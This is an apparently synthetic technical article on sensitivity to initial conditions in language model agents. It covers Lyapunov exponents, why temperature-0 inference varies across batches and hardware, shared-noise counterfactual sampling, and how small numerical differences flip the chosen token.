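# Sensitivity to Initial Conditions and Chaotic Divergence in Long-Horizon Language Model Agents

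## Chaos, randomness and how a language model agent runs

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes text that includes a command, a program executes the command, and the result becomes part of what the model reads next. One run can take hundreds of steps. A system is sensitive to initial conditions if two nearly identical starting states lead to widely separated later states under the same rule. This property is best known from weather forecasting. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups began to describe agents with the mathematics of chaos.

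In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran an agent twice on the same repair task in Django, a Python framework for websites. The task was to change Django's Paginator class, which splits long lists into pages, so that a program can loop over the pages directly. The agent used the model Qwen3-32B, and the software always chose the model's most probable next token (a word or a piece of one), with no deliberate randomness. Both runs produced the same first 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched one file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the Python syntax. The second searched a whole directory, got more of the surrounding code back and ended with a working fix.

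Bjarnason and colleagues picked this single pair of runs as an illustration, so it is plausible, but not measured, that a difference in phrasing led to the failed task. The runs diverged even though the rule and the starting point were the same. Bjarnason and colleagues point to the software and hardware underneath the model, where rounding and the order of arithmetic operations can vary from run to run. That would account for the first different token, but not for whether differences this small usually grow until they decide the outcome or usually fade.

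Randomness can't fully explain why an agent's runs differ, because small differences in the input also matter. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026), a study of five-agent committees, exact reruns were identical, but runs with slightly reworded inputs still diverged. We therefore need to know when small differences grow in an agent and when they die out, and how far ahead anyone can forecast a system in which they grow.

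### The agent loop as an iterated rule

Each token has an integer index in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes one score, a logit, for every entry in that vocabulary. A formula with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = e^(z_v / T) / Σ_w e^(z_w / T)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

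Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with logits 2 and 1. The first token has a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 99.995% at T = 0.1. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) therefore treats temperature as a noise level. In the limit as T goes to 0, the model always picks the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding, or "temperature 0", and both Django runs used it. In theory, the same input text then always produces the same next token.

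An agent runs this loop inside a second one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the outer loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The first prompt contains general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. If the model outputs a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a directory, the agent program executes it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model outputs a final message with no tool call.

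In Bolin's account, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. This lets the servers reuse earlier computation, but it also means that an odd phrase from step 3 is still part of the input at step 300. The exception is compaction, in which Codex replaces a conversation that is too long for the model's input limit with a shorter list of items that stands in for it. Bolin also describes how tool calls can change things outside the text. An agent's file edits, for example, remain whether or not the prompt mentions them.

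So the state of an agent has two parts, the context (everything the model reads) and the environment (files, running programs, whatever else the tools can reach). Bjarnason and colleagues write C_k for the context at step k, G_k for the model's output and R_k for the tool response. With E_k for the environment, one step is:

G_k = Model(C_k)

(R_k, E_(k+1)) = Tools(G_k, E_k)

C_(k+1) = C_k ⊕ G_k ⊕ R_k

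where ⊕ means "joined end to end". Put the three lines together and they make a single rule that takes the state at step k to the state at step k + 1. Feed the result back in and the rule produces the whole trajectory, the full ordered record of prompts, outputs and tool responses. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) has much the same structure in more formal dress: the system alternates between a mode in which the context grows one token at a time and a mode in which a tool runs and its result enters the context in one jump.

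An agent's state includes its environment as well as its context. Two runs can have identical contexts but different files on disk, and the next command that lists the directory will then return different text. Anyone who looks only at the context will see the same state lead to two different next states and conclude that the system is random, when the difference may come only from the part of the state they didn't observe. The time of day and the speed of a remote server are also part of the environment, and an experimenter can't easily reset those.

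### Determinism, sensitive dependence and the Lyapunov exponent

A deterministic dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and a rule that determines which state comes next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) describes this requirement as unique evolution, meaning that a given state is always followed by the same sequence of states. An idealized pendulum, without friction or air currents, is a standard example.

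A deterministic system is not necessarily predictable. Caprara and Vulpiani (2016), in *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics*, think people persistently confuse determinism with predictability, eminent philosophers included. On their account, determinism concerns how a system behaves, while predictability concerns what people can compute. A pendulum is both deterministic and predictable, but a chaotic system is deterministic and can't be predicted beyond a certain time.

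The modern study of such systems goes back to a 1963 paper by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. It used a greatly simplified model of convection, the motion of a fluid over a warm surface, with just three equations in three variables. Even in this simple model, trajectories from nearly identical starting points soon became very different. Maxwell and Poincaré had described the same kind of instability decades earlier, but sustained research began only after Lorenz's paper.

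Sensitive dependence comes in a weak and a strong form. In the weak form there is some fixed distance such that, however tightly one draws a circle around a starting state, the circle contains another start whose trajectory eventually gets at least that far away. Nothing in this definition concerns speed. The strong form adds exponential growth. If d(0) is the initial distance between two trajectories and d(t) the distance after t steps, then

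d(t) ≈ d(0) · e^(λt)

The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average exponential rate at which two very close trajectories separate. They move apart if λ is positive and come together if it is negative. An exponent of 0.1 means the distance between them grows by about 10% per step, and an exponent of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 means it doubles each step.

A system can have a positive Lyapunov exponent without being chaotic. Under the rule x → 1.1x, any two starting values separate exponentially, but the system isn't chaotic because the values run off towards infinity. In a chaotic system, trajectories stay within bounds, so they are folded back among each other as they separate. Caprara and Vulpiani require a deterministic rule, exponential separation, and motion that never settles into repetition. Adding boundedness gives a workable definition of chaos as bounded, non-repeating behaviour of a deterministic system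 with sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Mathematicians and physicists have not agreed on a single definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses half a dozen candidates and criticises most of them.

The exponential formula also gives a forecasting limit. Suppose a forecaster knows the starting state up to an error δ and can live with an error of Δ. Setting d(t) equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the predictability horizon:

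t* ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

Better measurement reduces δ, but the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the improvement, so each extra step requires reducing δ by the same factor again.

### A worked example

All this is easiest to see in the logistic map, a one-line rule for a number x between 0 and 1:

x → 4x(1 − x)

Each step multiplies the size of a small error at x by the slope of the rule, 4 − 8x, ignoring the sign. Here are the first six steps from x = 0.3.

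| Step | x before the step | Factor for this step | Total factor so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3000 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.8400 | 2.72 | 4.35 |
| 3 | 0.5376 | 0.30 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0.9943 | 3.95 | 5.18 |
| 5 | 0.0225 | 3.82 | 19.8 |
| 6 | 0.0879 | 3.30 | 65.2 |

The error grows unevenly. In the third step it shrinks to less than a third of its size, because x is close to 0.5, where the curve is flat. The Lyapunov exponent is the average of the logarithms of these factors over an infinitely long run. The same average over a limited number of steps is called a finite-time exponent, and it varies with the number of steps. Here it is 0.09 after three steps and 0.70 after six.

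The long-run value is known exactly, because this map happens to have a closed solution, which Ulam and von Neumann found. Write the starting value as x_0 = sin²(θ). Then x_n = sin²(2^n · θ), so each step doubles the angle, and with it any error in the angle. Hence λ = ln 2. (That six steps from 0.3 give a factor of 65, so close to 2^6 = 64, is mostly luck.)

An initial error of 10^-10 reaches order one after about ln(10^10) / ln 2 ≈ 33 steps. By then the error is as large as the whole range of x, and the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely, to 10^-13, extends the horizon from 33 steps to 43. Each extra decimal digit adds about 3.3 steps, no matter how many digits are already known.

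Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* by iterating the map with a fixed number of digits and comparing the result with an error-free calculation. With 500 digits and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula predicts a horizon of 1,654 steps, and the computed sequence went wrong at step 1,656. Using the exact solution made little difference (1,659 steps), because the factor 2^n magnifies the rounding error in the angle just as much.

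The horizon formula is too simple for most systems, and *Predictability*, a survey of the subject, gives two reasons. Growth rates fluctuate over finite times, as the table above shows, and the exponent describes infinitely small errors, while real errors and tolerances have a finite size. In a bounded system, the distance between two trajectories also stops growing once they are as far apart as two unrelated ones, so a growth rate fitted to data from beyond that point is meaningless.

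### What randomness adds

If we record an "H" whenever the logistic map is above one half and a "T" whenever it is below, the resulting sequence has the statistics of a fair coin for typical starting values. The difference from a real random process shows only when the process is restarted. Two runs of the map from exactly the same number agree forever, whereas random coin tosses have no starting state that could be reproduced to make two series agree.

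Many systems have both ingredients. A random dynamical system is one that, in the description of *Sharkovskiis theorem under small random perturbations* (2026), evolves under deterministic dynamics and a driving noise together. The simplest version, which *Existence of multiple noise-induced transitions in a Lasota-Mackey map* (2021) uses, applies a fixed rule and then adds a random number:

x_(n+1) = f(x_n) + ξ_n

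Such a system still has a Lyapunov exponent, which is the same average of logarithms as before, taken along the noisy trajectory. It measures how fast two nearby starts separate or converge on average when both receive the *same* noise.

Spread between runs is not, on its own, evidence of sensitivity to initial conditions, because randomness can also cause it. For example, a system might halve x and add a random number at each step. If two copies start a distance of 1 apart and receive identical noise, the noise cancels in the difference, which halves each time, so after ten steps the copies are about a thousandth apart. The Lyapunov exponent is −ln 2, the same size as the logistic map's but negative, so the system is not sensitive to initial conditions. But two copies that start at the same point and receive different noise will keep differing.

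A sampled language model fits the definition literally, thanks to the Gumbel-max trick. For every token in the vocabulary, the trick draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the token's logit, then outputs the token with the largest sum. With logits of 2 and 1 and random numbers of 0.1 and 1.5, the sums are 2.1 and 2.5, so the output is the less probable token. This procedure selects each token with exactly its softmax probability at T = 1; for other temperatures, one divides the logits by T first. The model's calculation is fixed, and all the randomness comes from the list of random numbers. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which is about generating variants of student essays, stores that list, changes the input and reuses the same numbers with the new logits. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) used the same method earlier to examine what a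 model would have written if its input had been different.

A sampled agent is thus a random dynamical system, in which the current state and noise determine the next state. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) writes an agent's state in nearly this form, as a fixed function of the previous state, the outside inputs and the sampling noise, though it offers this only as an interpretation, since nobody can observe the true state space of a deployed system. Greedy decoding removes the sampling noise. If the arithmetic and the tools were also perfectly repeatable, the system would be deterministic and one could ask whether it was chaotic in the textbook sense, but the arithmetic in the Django runs evidently wasn't perfectly repeatable.

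The theory is still an awkward fit for text, for two reasons. Tokens are discrete, so no prompt is arbitrarily close to another. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) therefore perturbed the numerical vectors that encode the prompt instead of its wording in *Chaos in reason*. The context also keeps growing, so, as Farid points out, text generation never returns to an earlier state, and any loop or attractor can only be a pattern in the most recent tokens.

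## Separating sensitivity to small changes from random variation between runs

Two runs of an agent can differ for four reasons. The software may have drawn different random numbers when it picked the tokens, the arithmetic may have rounded differently, the environment may have changed, or the input may have differed. To measure the effect of a small change in the input, an experimenter has to switch off the other three, or at least hold them fixed.

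Token sampling is the easiest source of random variation to deal with. The experimenter can remove it with greedy decoding or make it repeatable with a seed, a starting number from which the software generates its random numbers. On a shared server, a seed works only if each request keeps its own random numbers. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ties them to the request because a request can move to a different slot on the server while the model is still writing.

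The environment is harder to hold fixed. In a simulation, one can save the complete state, restore it twice and change one thing in one copy, as *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) does in a simulated physical world. The environment may still have random events, and *Look Back* (2026) points out that two runs from the same starting state don't automatically share them. For software agents, *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) filters environments by whether they behave consistently over three reruns. That catches the worst cases, but a command that goes wrong one time in ten will still pass all three checks 73% of the time. Live web search needs a cache that stores each response and returns it when the same query is repeated, but this doesn't help once the two runs send different queries.

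The input can also change by accident. For instance, Codex's first prompt describes the working directory, so running the same task in a folder with a different name changes the input.

### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic on a shared server

At temperature 0 there are no random draws, so with a fixed input and no tools only the arithmetic can vary. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004, which rounds to 1000, and the same happens twice more, so the answer is 1000. In pairs, 1000 + 4 again rounds to 1000, but 4 + 4 = 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008 rounds to 1010. (The exact sum is 1012.)

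The order of addition can depend on how much other work the graphics processor (GPU) has. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If this is the only row to add up, the program splits it between two of the GPU's processing units to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each unit can be given whole rows, and the program computes a + b + c + d from left to right. The two orders can produce different sums for the same row.

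Servers process requests from many users together in a batch because this is faster. The batch size changes from one token to the next as requests arrive and finish. It affects the order in which numbers are added, which affects the rounding errors and therefore the last digits of the logits. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) found that these errors can grow or vanish as they pass through the model's layers. If the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, a surviving error can swap them, and the model then continues a different text.

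This explanation comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. He multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times and got exactly the same bits every time. In a typical language model, no step from prompt to logits depends on the order in which the GPU's thousands of parallel calculations finish, although many people had believed that this arbitrary order made GPUs unpredictable. The server would return the same output if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a user can't control what everyone else sends.

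He then asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. There were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers shared their first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", so most of the branching must have happened later, among the 992. When he switched to batch-invariant kernels, which are GPU programs that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

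This result is hard to reconcile with *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, in which Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues treat the irregular order of parallel execution as a source of intrinsic randomness and argue that it makes each run of a large model unrepeatable. Since they concede that deterministic algorithms exist but are usually slower, the question becomes whether the slowdown is acceptable, and they doubt that complete determinism is practical for the most advanced models.

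Changing the hardware also changes the order of additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Results varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or nearly three problems. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. Some pairs of set-ups must have differed by more than these standard deviations, which are often misquoted as the largest differences observed. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, the standard deviations were 1.71 points and 211 tokens.

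Those results were for BF16, a common 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. In BF16, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, diverged somewhere across the set-ups, compared with only 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time. LayerCast, a compromise by Yuan and colleagues, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%. More digits make a swap between two tokens rarer, but only adding numbers in a fixed order rules it out.

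### Deterministic inference in 2026

A fixed order is now an ordinary option in the software that runs open models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on Thinking Machines Lab's kernels to add a deterministic mode to SGLang, a widely used serving program. vLLM, a competing program, has a batch-invariant mode.

These modes don't yet work for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared logits bit by bit while varying the batch, how the server split a long prompt, and whether it reused or repeated earlier computations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the logits matched in all 784 comparisons under vLLM's batch-invariant mode. With Gemma3-4B, both programs' deterministic modes produced mismatches in every category. In one vLLM configuration, the logits matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches and in none of the 90 between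 ways of splitting the prompt.

Reusing earlier computations matters particularly for agents, because their prompts grow at every step. The server normally keeps these computations, but may have to discard and repeat them when memory runs short. If the repeated computations round differently from the stored ones, the agent's next token can depend on how full the server's memory was. However, Qin and colleagues' test is stricter than most agent experiments need, because a mismatch in the last bit of a logit usually leaves the chosen token unchanged.

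Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, with a computer-checked proof that such choices can't affect the logits. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The guarantee holds for one GPU and one fixed configuration. Batch-invariant kernels still give different results on different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gets bit-identical results across GPU types by restricting the arithmetic to one standard operation that they all round the same way.

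Making inference deterministic slows it down. In He's test on a smaller model, a job of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Zhao and colleagues measured a larger slowdown, from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds for each step that adds one token to each of 32 texts. Their system takes 32.6 milliseconds. It processes every new prompt alone and then pads the batch with dummy entries to a constant size, so that the ordinary fast kernels always add numbers in the same order.

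*LLM-42* (2026) found that one deterministic request in a batch of 11 cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%, because every request then had to use the slow kernels. It suggested this might be why, at the start of 2026, people used deterministic inference mainly for debugging and verification. Qin and colleagues report that by September DeepSeek had built batch-invariant kernels into the training of its V4 model.

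Researchers who run an open model on their own hardware can usually get repeatable output if they accept the slowdown and check that it works for their model. Those who use a model on a company's servers can't choose the kernels or see the batch, so they depend on what the company offers.

### Four ways to compare two runs

A run's noise is everything random about it: the sampling draws, the variable rounding, and whatever the environment does on its own. Two runs can share their input, their noise, both, or neither.

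| | Same noise | Different noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same input | Exact rerun: any difference reveals a source the experimenter failed to control | The spread of outcomes for one input, from all sources of noise together |
| Different input | The effect of the change on an individual run | Both effects mixed; averages over many runs can still show a shift in the outcomes |

Before testing an edit to the prompt, researchers have to repeat the original run with nothing changed, as a control. If the repeat doesn't reproduce every token, a difference that appears after the edit may have nothing to do with the edit. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a test of household robots in simulation, runs each task twice, once normally and once with a disturbance, from the same simulator state and with the same random seed for the program that controls the robot. A separate check showed that the action sequences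 were repeatable with a shared seed but not without one. The committee study from the introduction used the same control with language models.

When the input is changed and the noise is held fixed, any difference between the runs comes from the input. The definition of sensitive dependence requires this comparison because it concerns nearby starting states under the *same* rule.

Most agent studies don't allow this comparison. Bjarnason and colleagues note that researchers usually run an agent only once per task, which leaves no second run to compare. Studies with repeated runs mostly keep the input fixed and let the noise vary, as Bjarnason and colleagues did with ten runs per task. This design measures how reliable an agent is, but it can't show how much of the spread comes from each cause, even at temperature 0, where rounding and the environment still vary together.

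Rounding differences are small disturbances too, so if they lead to very different trajectories, that is some evidence of sensitivity. One example is the 80 different answers Horace He got to the same prompt about Feynman. But the experimenter doesn't know how large the disturbances were or where they entered, so can't calculate a growth rate.

The remaining combination, different inputs and different noise, occurs when someone rewords a prompt and runs the agent again. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and the rewording has no effect. Two independent runs will still have different outcomes about half the time, so someone who looks at a few pairs might conclude that the agent is extremely sensitive to wording. Averaging many runs per prompt would show that the success rates are equal. But they would also be equal if the rewording changed the outcome of many individual runs, half for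 the better and half for the worse. Distinguishing these two cases requires running both prompts with the same noise.

Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, measured how much of the disagreement between runs comes from random variation. They trained small models to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia, with tools that always return the same result for the same query. To judge whether a particular turn had helped, they replaced it with an alternative and reran the rest of the episode. When both runs in a pair shared the same noise after the replaced turn, 71% of pairs ended with the same result, compared with 48% when the noise was independent. A good part of the disagreement under independent noise was therefore not caused by the replaced turn.

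### Comparing runs with shared noise

The Gumbel-max trick makes shared noise possible for text. In symbols, it is

next token = argmax_v (z_v / T + g_v)

where g_v is the random number for token v and argmax_v picks the token with the largest sum. The experimenter stores one set of these numbers for each position in the text and reuses them with the edited prompt.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes how to reuse randomness even when nobody stored the random numbers behind a text, by inferring ones that could have produced it and applying them to a changed model or prompt.

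*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* illustrates the effect of sharing randomness between runs with a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. The model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in the original run and 0.7 and 0.3 after the change. If the original run produced A, the second run will also produce A, because the change made A more likely. If the original run produced B, the second run may switch to A.

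de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, give the exact probability that two runs with shared noise both produce token k. If p and q are the probabilities before and after the change, it is

P(both k) = p_k q_k / (p_k q_k + Σ_(i≠k) max(p_i q_k, q_i p_k))

For A this is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.6, and for B it is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.28) = 0.3. The two runs therefore agree 90% of the time, compared with 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% if the draws were independent.

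In this example, 90% is also the highest agreement any method could achieve. The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences, here (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, start from the known result that if the distance is D, no way of linking the two draws can make them agree with a probability above 1 − D. Reaching that limit in general requires knowing both sets of probabilities when drawing. Shared Gumbel noise doesn't require this, so the experimenter can add another variant of the prompt at any time. Agreement may then fall short of the limit, but they prove that it is never below (1 − D) / (1 + D). In their tests on real next-token probabilities, agreement often came close to the limit.

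Suppose a small edit to the prompt of a longer text shifts the next-token probabilities by a total variation of 0.001 at every position, as long as the two texts still agree. If the two runs' random draws are linked in the best possible way, the texts agree at each token with probability 0.999 and are still identical after n tokens with probability 0.999^n. This probability drops below one half at n = ln 2 / −ln 0.999 ≈ 693. For independent draws, assume a 0.9 chance of matching at each token, which is about right for a model that gives its first choice a 95% probability.

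| | Chance of a match per token | Median first split | Chance that 500 tokens are identical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible linking | 0.999 | token 693 | 61% |
| Shared Gumbel noise, guaranteed minimum | 0.998 | token 347 | 37% |
| Independent draws | 0.9 | token 7 | about 10^-23 |

With independent draws, the texts split near token 7 even if the edit doesn't change the probabilities, so an early split between two independently sampled runs is not evidence of sensitivity. With shared noise, the texts split only if the edit changes the probabilities, so the position of the split is evidence about the edit's effect.

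A constant shift of 0.001 is unrealistic, because most tokens in a text are nearly certain and a few are highly uncertain. However, uneven shifts may not move the median split much. If the edit shifts only every hundredth token, but by 0.1, the average shift is still 0.001, and under the best linking the median split comes at the seventh shifted token, which is token 700.

A more serious objection is that the position of the first split depends partly on the sampling method. The Gumbel trick is one way to turn random numbers into tokens. Another is to lay the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and choose the token whose segment contains a random number. Both methods give every token the correct probability, but with shared noise they can split the same pair of runs at different places. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), which uses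 shared noise to compare different models, leaves open how sensitive its results are to the choice of the Gumbel method. The total variation depends only on the two sets of probabilities and not on the sampling method, so it would make sense to report it alongside the position of the split.

### When the texts fall out of alignment

Shared noise quickly becomes less useful after two runs first diverge. If one run writes "the file" where the other writes "the old file", every word they share after that is one position later in the second run. If the random numbers are stored by position, the same word is then sampled with different numbers in each run. De Mijolla and colleagues note that noise tied to positions makes the same token more likely at the same position, but not at neighbouring ones. The runs will keep drifting apart, but much of this drift now comes from different random draws,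 as it does in independent runs.

Two methods partly solve this problem. De Mijolla and colleagues reuse one set of random numbers throughout the text and rescale it after every token so that each text still has the correct probability. If the random numbers make a word more likely, they still do so when the word comes a little earlier or later. For agents, Surio and colleagues label each set of random numbers with the turn, the line within the turn, and the position within the line, so two runs that differ in the length of one line realign at the next.

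Surio and colleagues measured how much these labels help by correlating the final results of the original and altered episodes. The correlation was 0.57 with the full labels, 0.49 without the restart at each line, 0.29 with one ordinary seed for the whole episode and 0.02 with independent noise. Serving programs offer an ordinary seed, so an experimenter who sets the same seed for two prompts loses about half of the benefit. The correlation was 0.72 for turns that barely affected the chance of success and 0.21 for those that affected it most.

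Tools that involve chance need the same treatment. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) attaches the environment's random draws to named events instead of assigning them in order, so that an extra action in one run doesn't shift all the later draws. But the same draw can still have different consequences in the two runs because their histories differ by then, and the paper shows with a counterexample that sharing draws doesn't always reduce the variance.

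Nobody has shown that these methods work over hundreds of steps. Surio and colleagues, whose agents made at most eight searches, expect the link between two runs to weaken over long continuations. In a long trajectory, researchers can use shared noise to find where the runs first split and whether the edit caused it. To judge how far apart the runs are after that, they need many pairs, and they need to compare those distances with the distances between runs from the same prompt that differ only in noise.

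## How a tiny numerical difference becomes a different word

The numbers inside a model start to differ between two runs before the words do, often many tokens earlier. Suppose two servers receive the same prompt and one rounds a single sum differently. The next word changes only if this difference carries through the model's layers and changes which token gets the highest score, and most such differences don't.

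The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (1,536 of them in the small reasoning model that Jaca and colleagues studied). The vectors pass through a series of layers, 28 in that model, and the final vector at the last position determines the logits. Each layer has two main blocks. The attention block updates each position's vector with information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward block then transforms each vector separately. A normalisation step rescales the vectors before each block, and a residual connection adds the block's input back to its output.

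### Stretching and shrinking inside the layers

In the logistic map, the slope of the rule determined how much one step magnified a small error. A vector can change in many directions, so the Jacobian, a table of slopes, replaces the single slope. Each entry gives the change in one output number per unit of change in one input number. For example, if a block triples the first number of a vector and halves the second, an error in the first grows threefold, an error in the second shrinks by half, and an error in both changes by a factor between one half and three. The largest factor for any direction (here 3) is the Jacobian's spectral norm.

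Jaca and colleagues calculated this factor block by block in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. In the feed-forward blocks, the factor was above 1 in every layer, and even an error in a random direction grew on average in all but the first few layers. The results were qualitatively the same for Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model with a different design.

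Attention computes a weighted average of the vectors at earlier positions. Small errors in those vectors carry over into the average, but averaging alone can't magnify them. However, the weights also depend on the vectors, so a perturbation can shift attention from one word to another, which can magnify the error. The largest stretching factor for attention was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. At that rate, a context 100 times as long would have a factor ten times as large, though this is a worst case and the experiments used contexts of at most 3,096 tokens.

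Normalisation counteracts this growth. It divides each vector by its typical size, so if a block has doubled a vector and its error, the next normalisation halves both. It also removes any part of the error that only makes the vector longer or shorter, because multiplying a vector by 1.01 doesn't change its normalised form. The residual connection preserves that part because it carries the vector around the block without normalising it.

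To find the net effect, Jaca and colleagues perturbed one token's vector and tracked the difference through every layer. It grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last ones, even though the feed-forward blocks on their own stretch differences most in the final layers. The researchers interpret the shrinkage as the model settling on its next token. In the middle layers, the difference was proportional to the initial perturbation, except that rounding in the 16-bit number format kept it from falling below about 0.0005.

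### Plateaus and jumps

A small difference can grow proportionally only if the computer can represent it. Islam and colleagues shifted the input vectors of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B by amounts the computer could barely represent, and recorded the final vector, from which the model computes the logits. They found three regimes. The sizes below are for Llama with 32-bit numbers.

| Regime | Size of the shift | Effect on the final vector |
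| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | Below roughly 10^-10 | None: every bit stays the same |
| Rounding-dominated (Islam and colleagues call it chaotic) | Around 10^-10 | Sudden jumps, about equally large for every direction of the shift |
| Signal-dominated | Much larger, for example 0.1 | A change that depends on the direction, as the Jacobian predicts |

The edge of the constant regime was near 10^-10 in all 4,096 directions tested. It varied only about threefold, although the Jacobian's stretching factors for those directions ranged from almost zero to 615. Whether such a small shift has any effect therefore depends on rounding and very little on the stretching factors. The regimes begin at larger shifts with 16-bit numbers and at smaller shifts with 64-bit numbers, but they don't disappear.

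Islam and colleagues also increased the shift in very small steps and divided the change in the final vector at each step by the step size. The median of this ratio was exactly 0 for both models and both sets of prompts, while the mean was between 260,000 and 8.8 million. The two differ so much because most steps leave the output unchanged and a few make it jump. For example, if 999 out of 1,000 steps change nothing and one step of 10^-12 moves the final vector by 0.001, the ratio for that step is a billion. The mean is then a million and the median is 0.

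The jumps were small, even though a mean in the millions suggests explosive growth. The final vector moved by at most 0.015 in one of the four tests and by less than 0.0004 in the others. The gap between the two highest logits averaged at least 0.5 and hardly changed, so the typical prompt never came close to producing a different next token.

The staircase also makes it hard to measure a growth rate. The Lyapunov exponent is defined in the limit of ever smaller initial differences, but in a real model the ratio of output change to input change is zero on a plateau and enormous at a jump. In one test, Islam and colleagues got an apparent stretching factor above 900, although the exact calculation gives a maximum of 615. Averaging over 100 slightly shifted copies of the input removed the rounding noise that had caused the excess, and the estimate fell to about 600.

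The arithmetic produces differences as small as 10^-10, while even a one-word edit to a prompt is normally large enough to be in the signal-dominated regime.

### The logit margin

A difference in the final vector affects the output text only if it changes which token is chosen. The logit margin is the gap between the model's two highest token scores, or logits. Suppose these are 20 and 17, and a perturbation lowers the first by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. The logits become 19.9 and 17.1, and greedy decoding still picks the same token. If they had started at 20 and 19.9, the same perturbation would have made them 19.9 and 20, and greedy decoding would have picked the other token.

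In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), Du, Khan and colleagues give the exact condition. If z_1 is the leading token's logit and z_v that of any other token v, the choice changes if and only if, for some v,

Δz_v − Δz_1 > z_1 − z_v

where Δz is the change in a logit. In other words, the perturbation has to help some other token, relative to the leader, by more than that token's deficit. (The same condition applies to sampling with shared noise, if one replaces each logit with the sum that the Gumbel-max trick compares.)

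Du and colleagues ran the same models with greedy decoding in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, on the same hardware. Depending on the model and the task, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different texts. With the smallest model, TinyLlama-1.1B, they checked whether texts diverged because more rounding error had built up in the layers, but the error was about the same size in texts that diverged and texts that didn't. The median margin, however, was about 0.00001 where texts split, compared with 5.9 at matched positions in texts that stayed identical.

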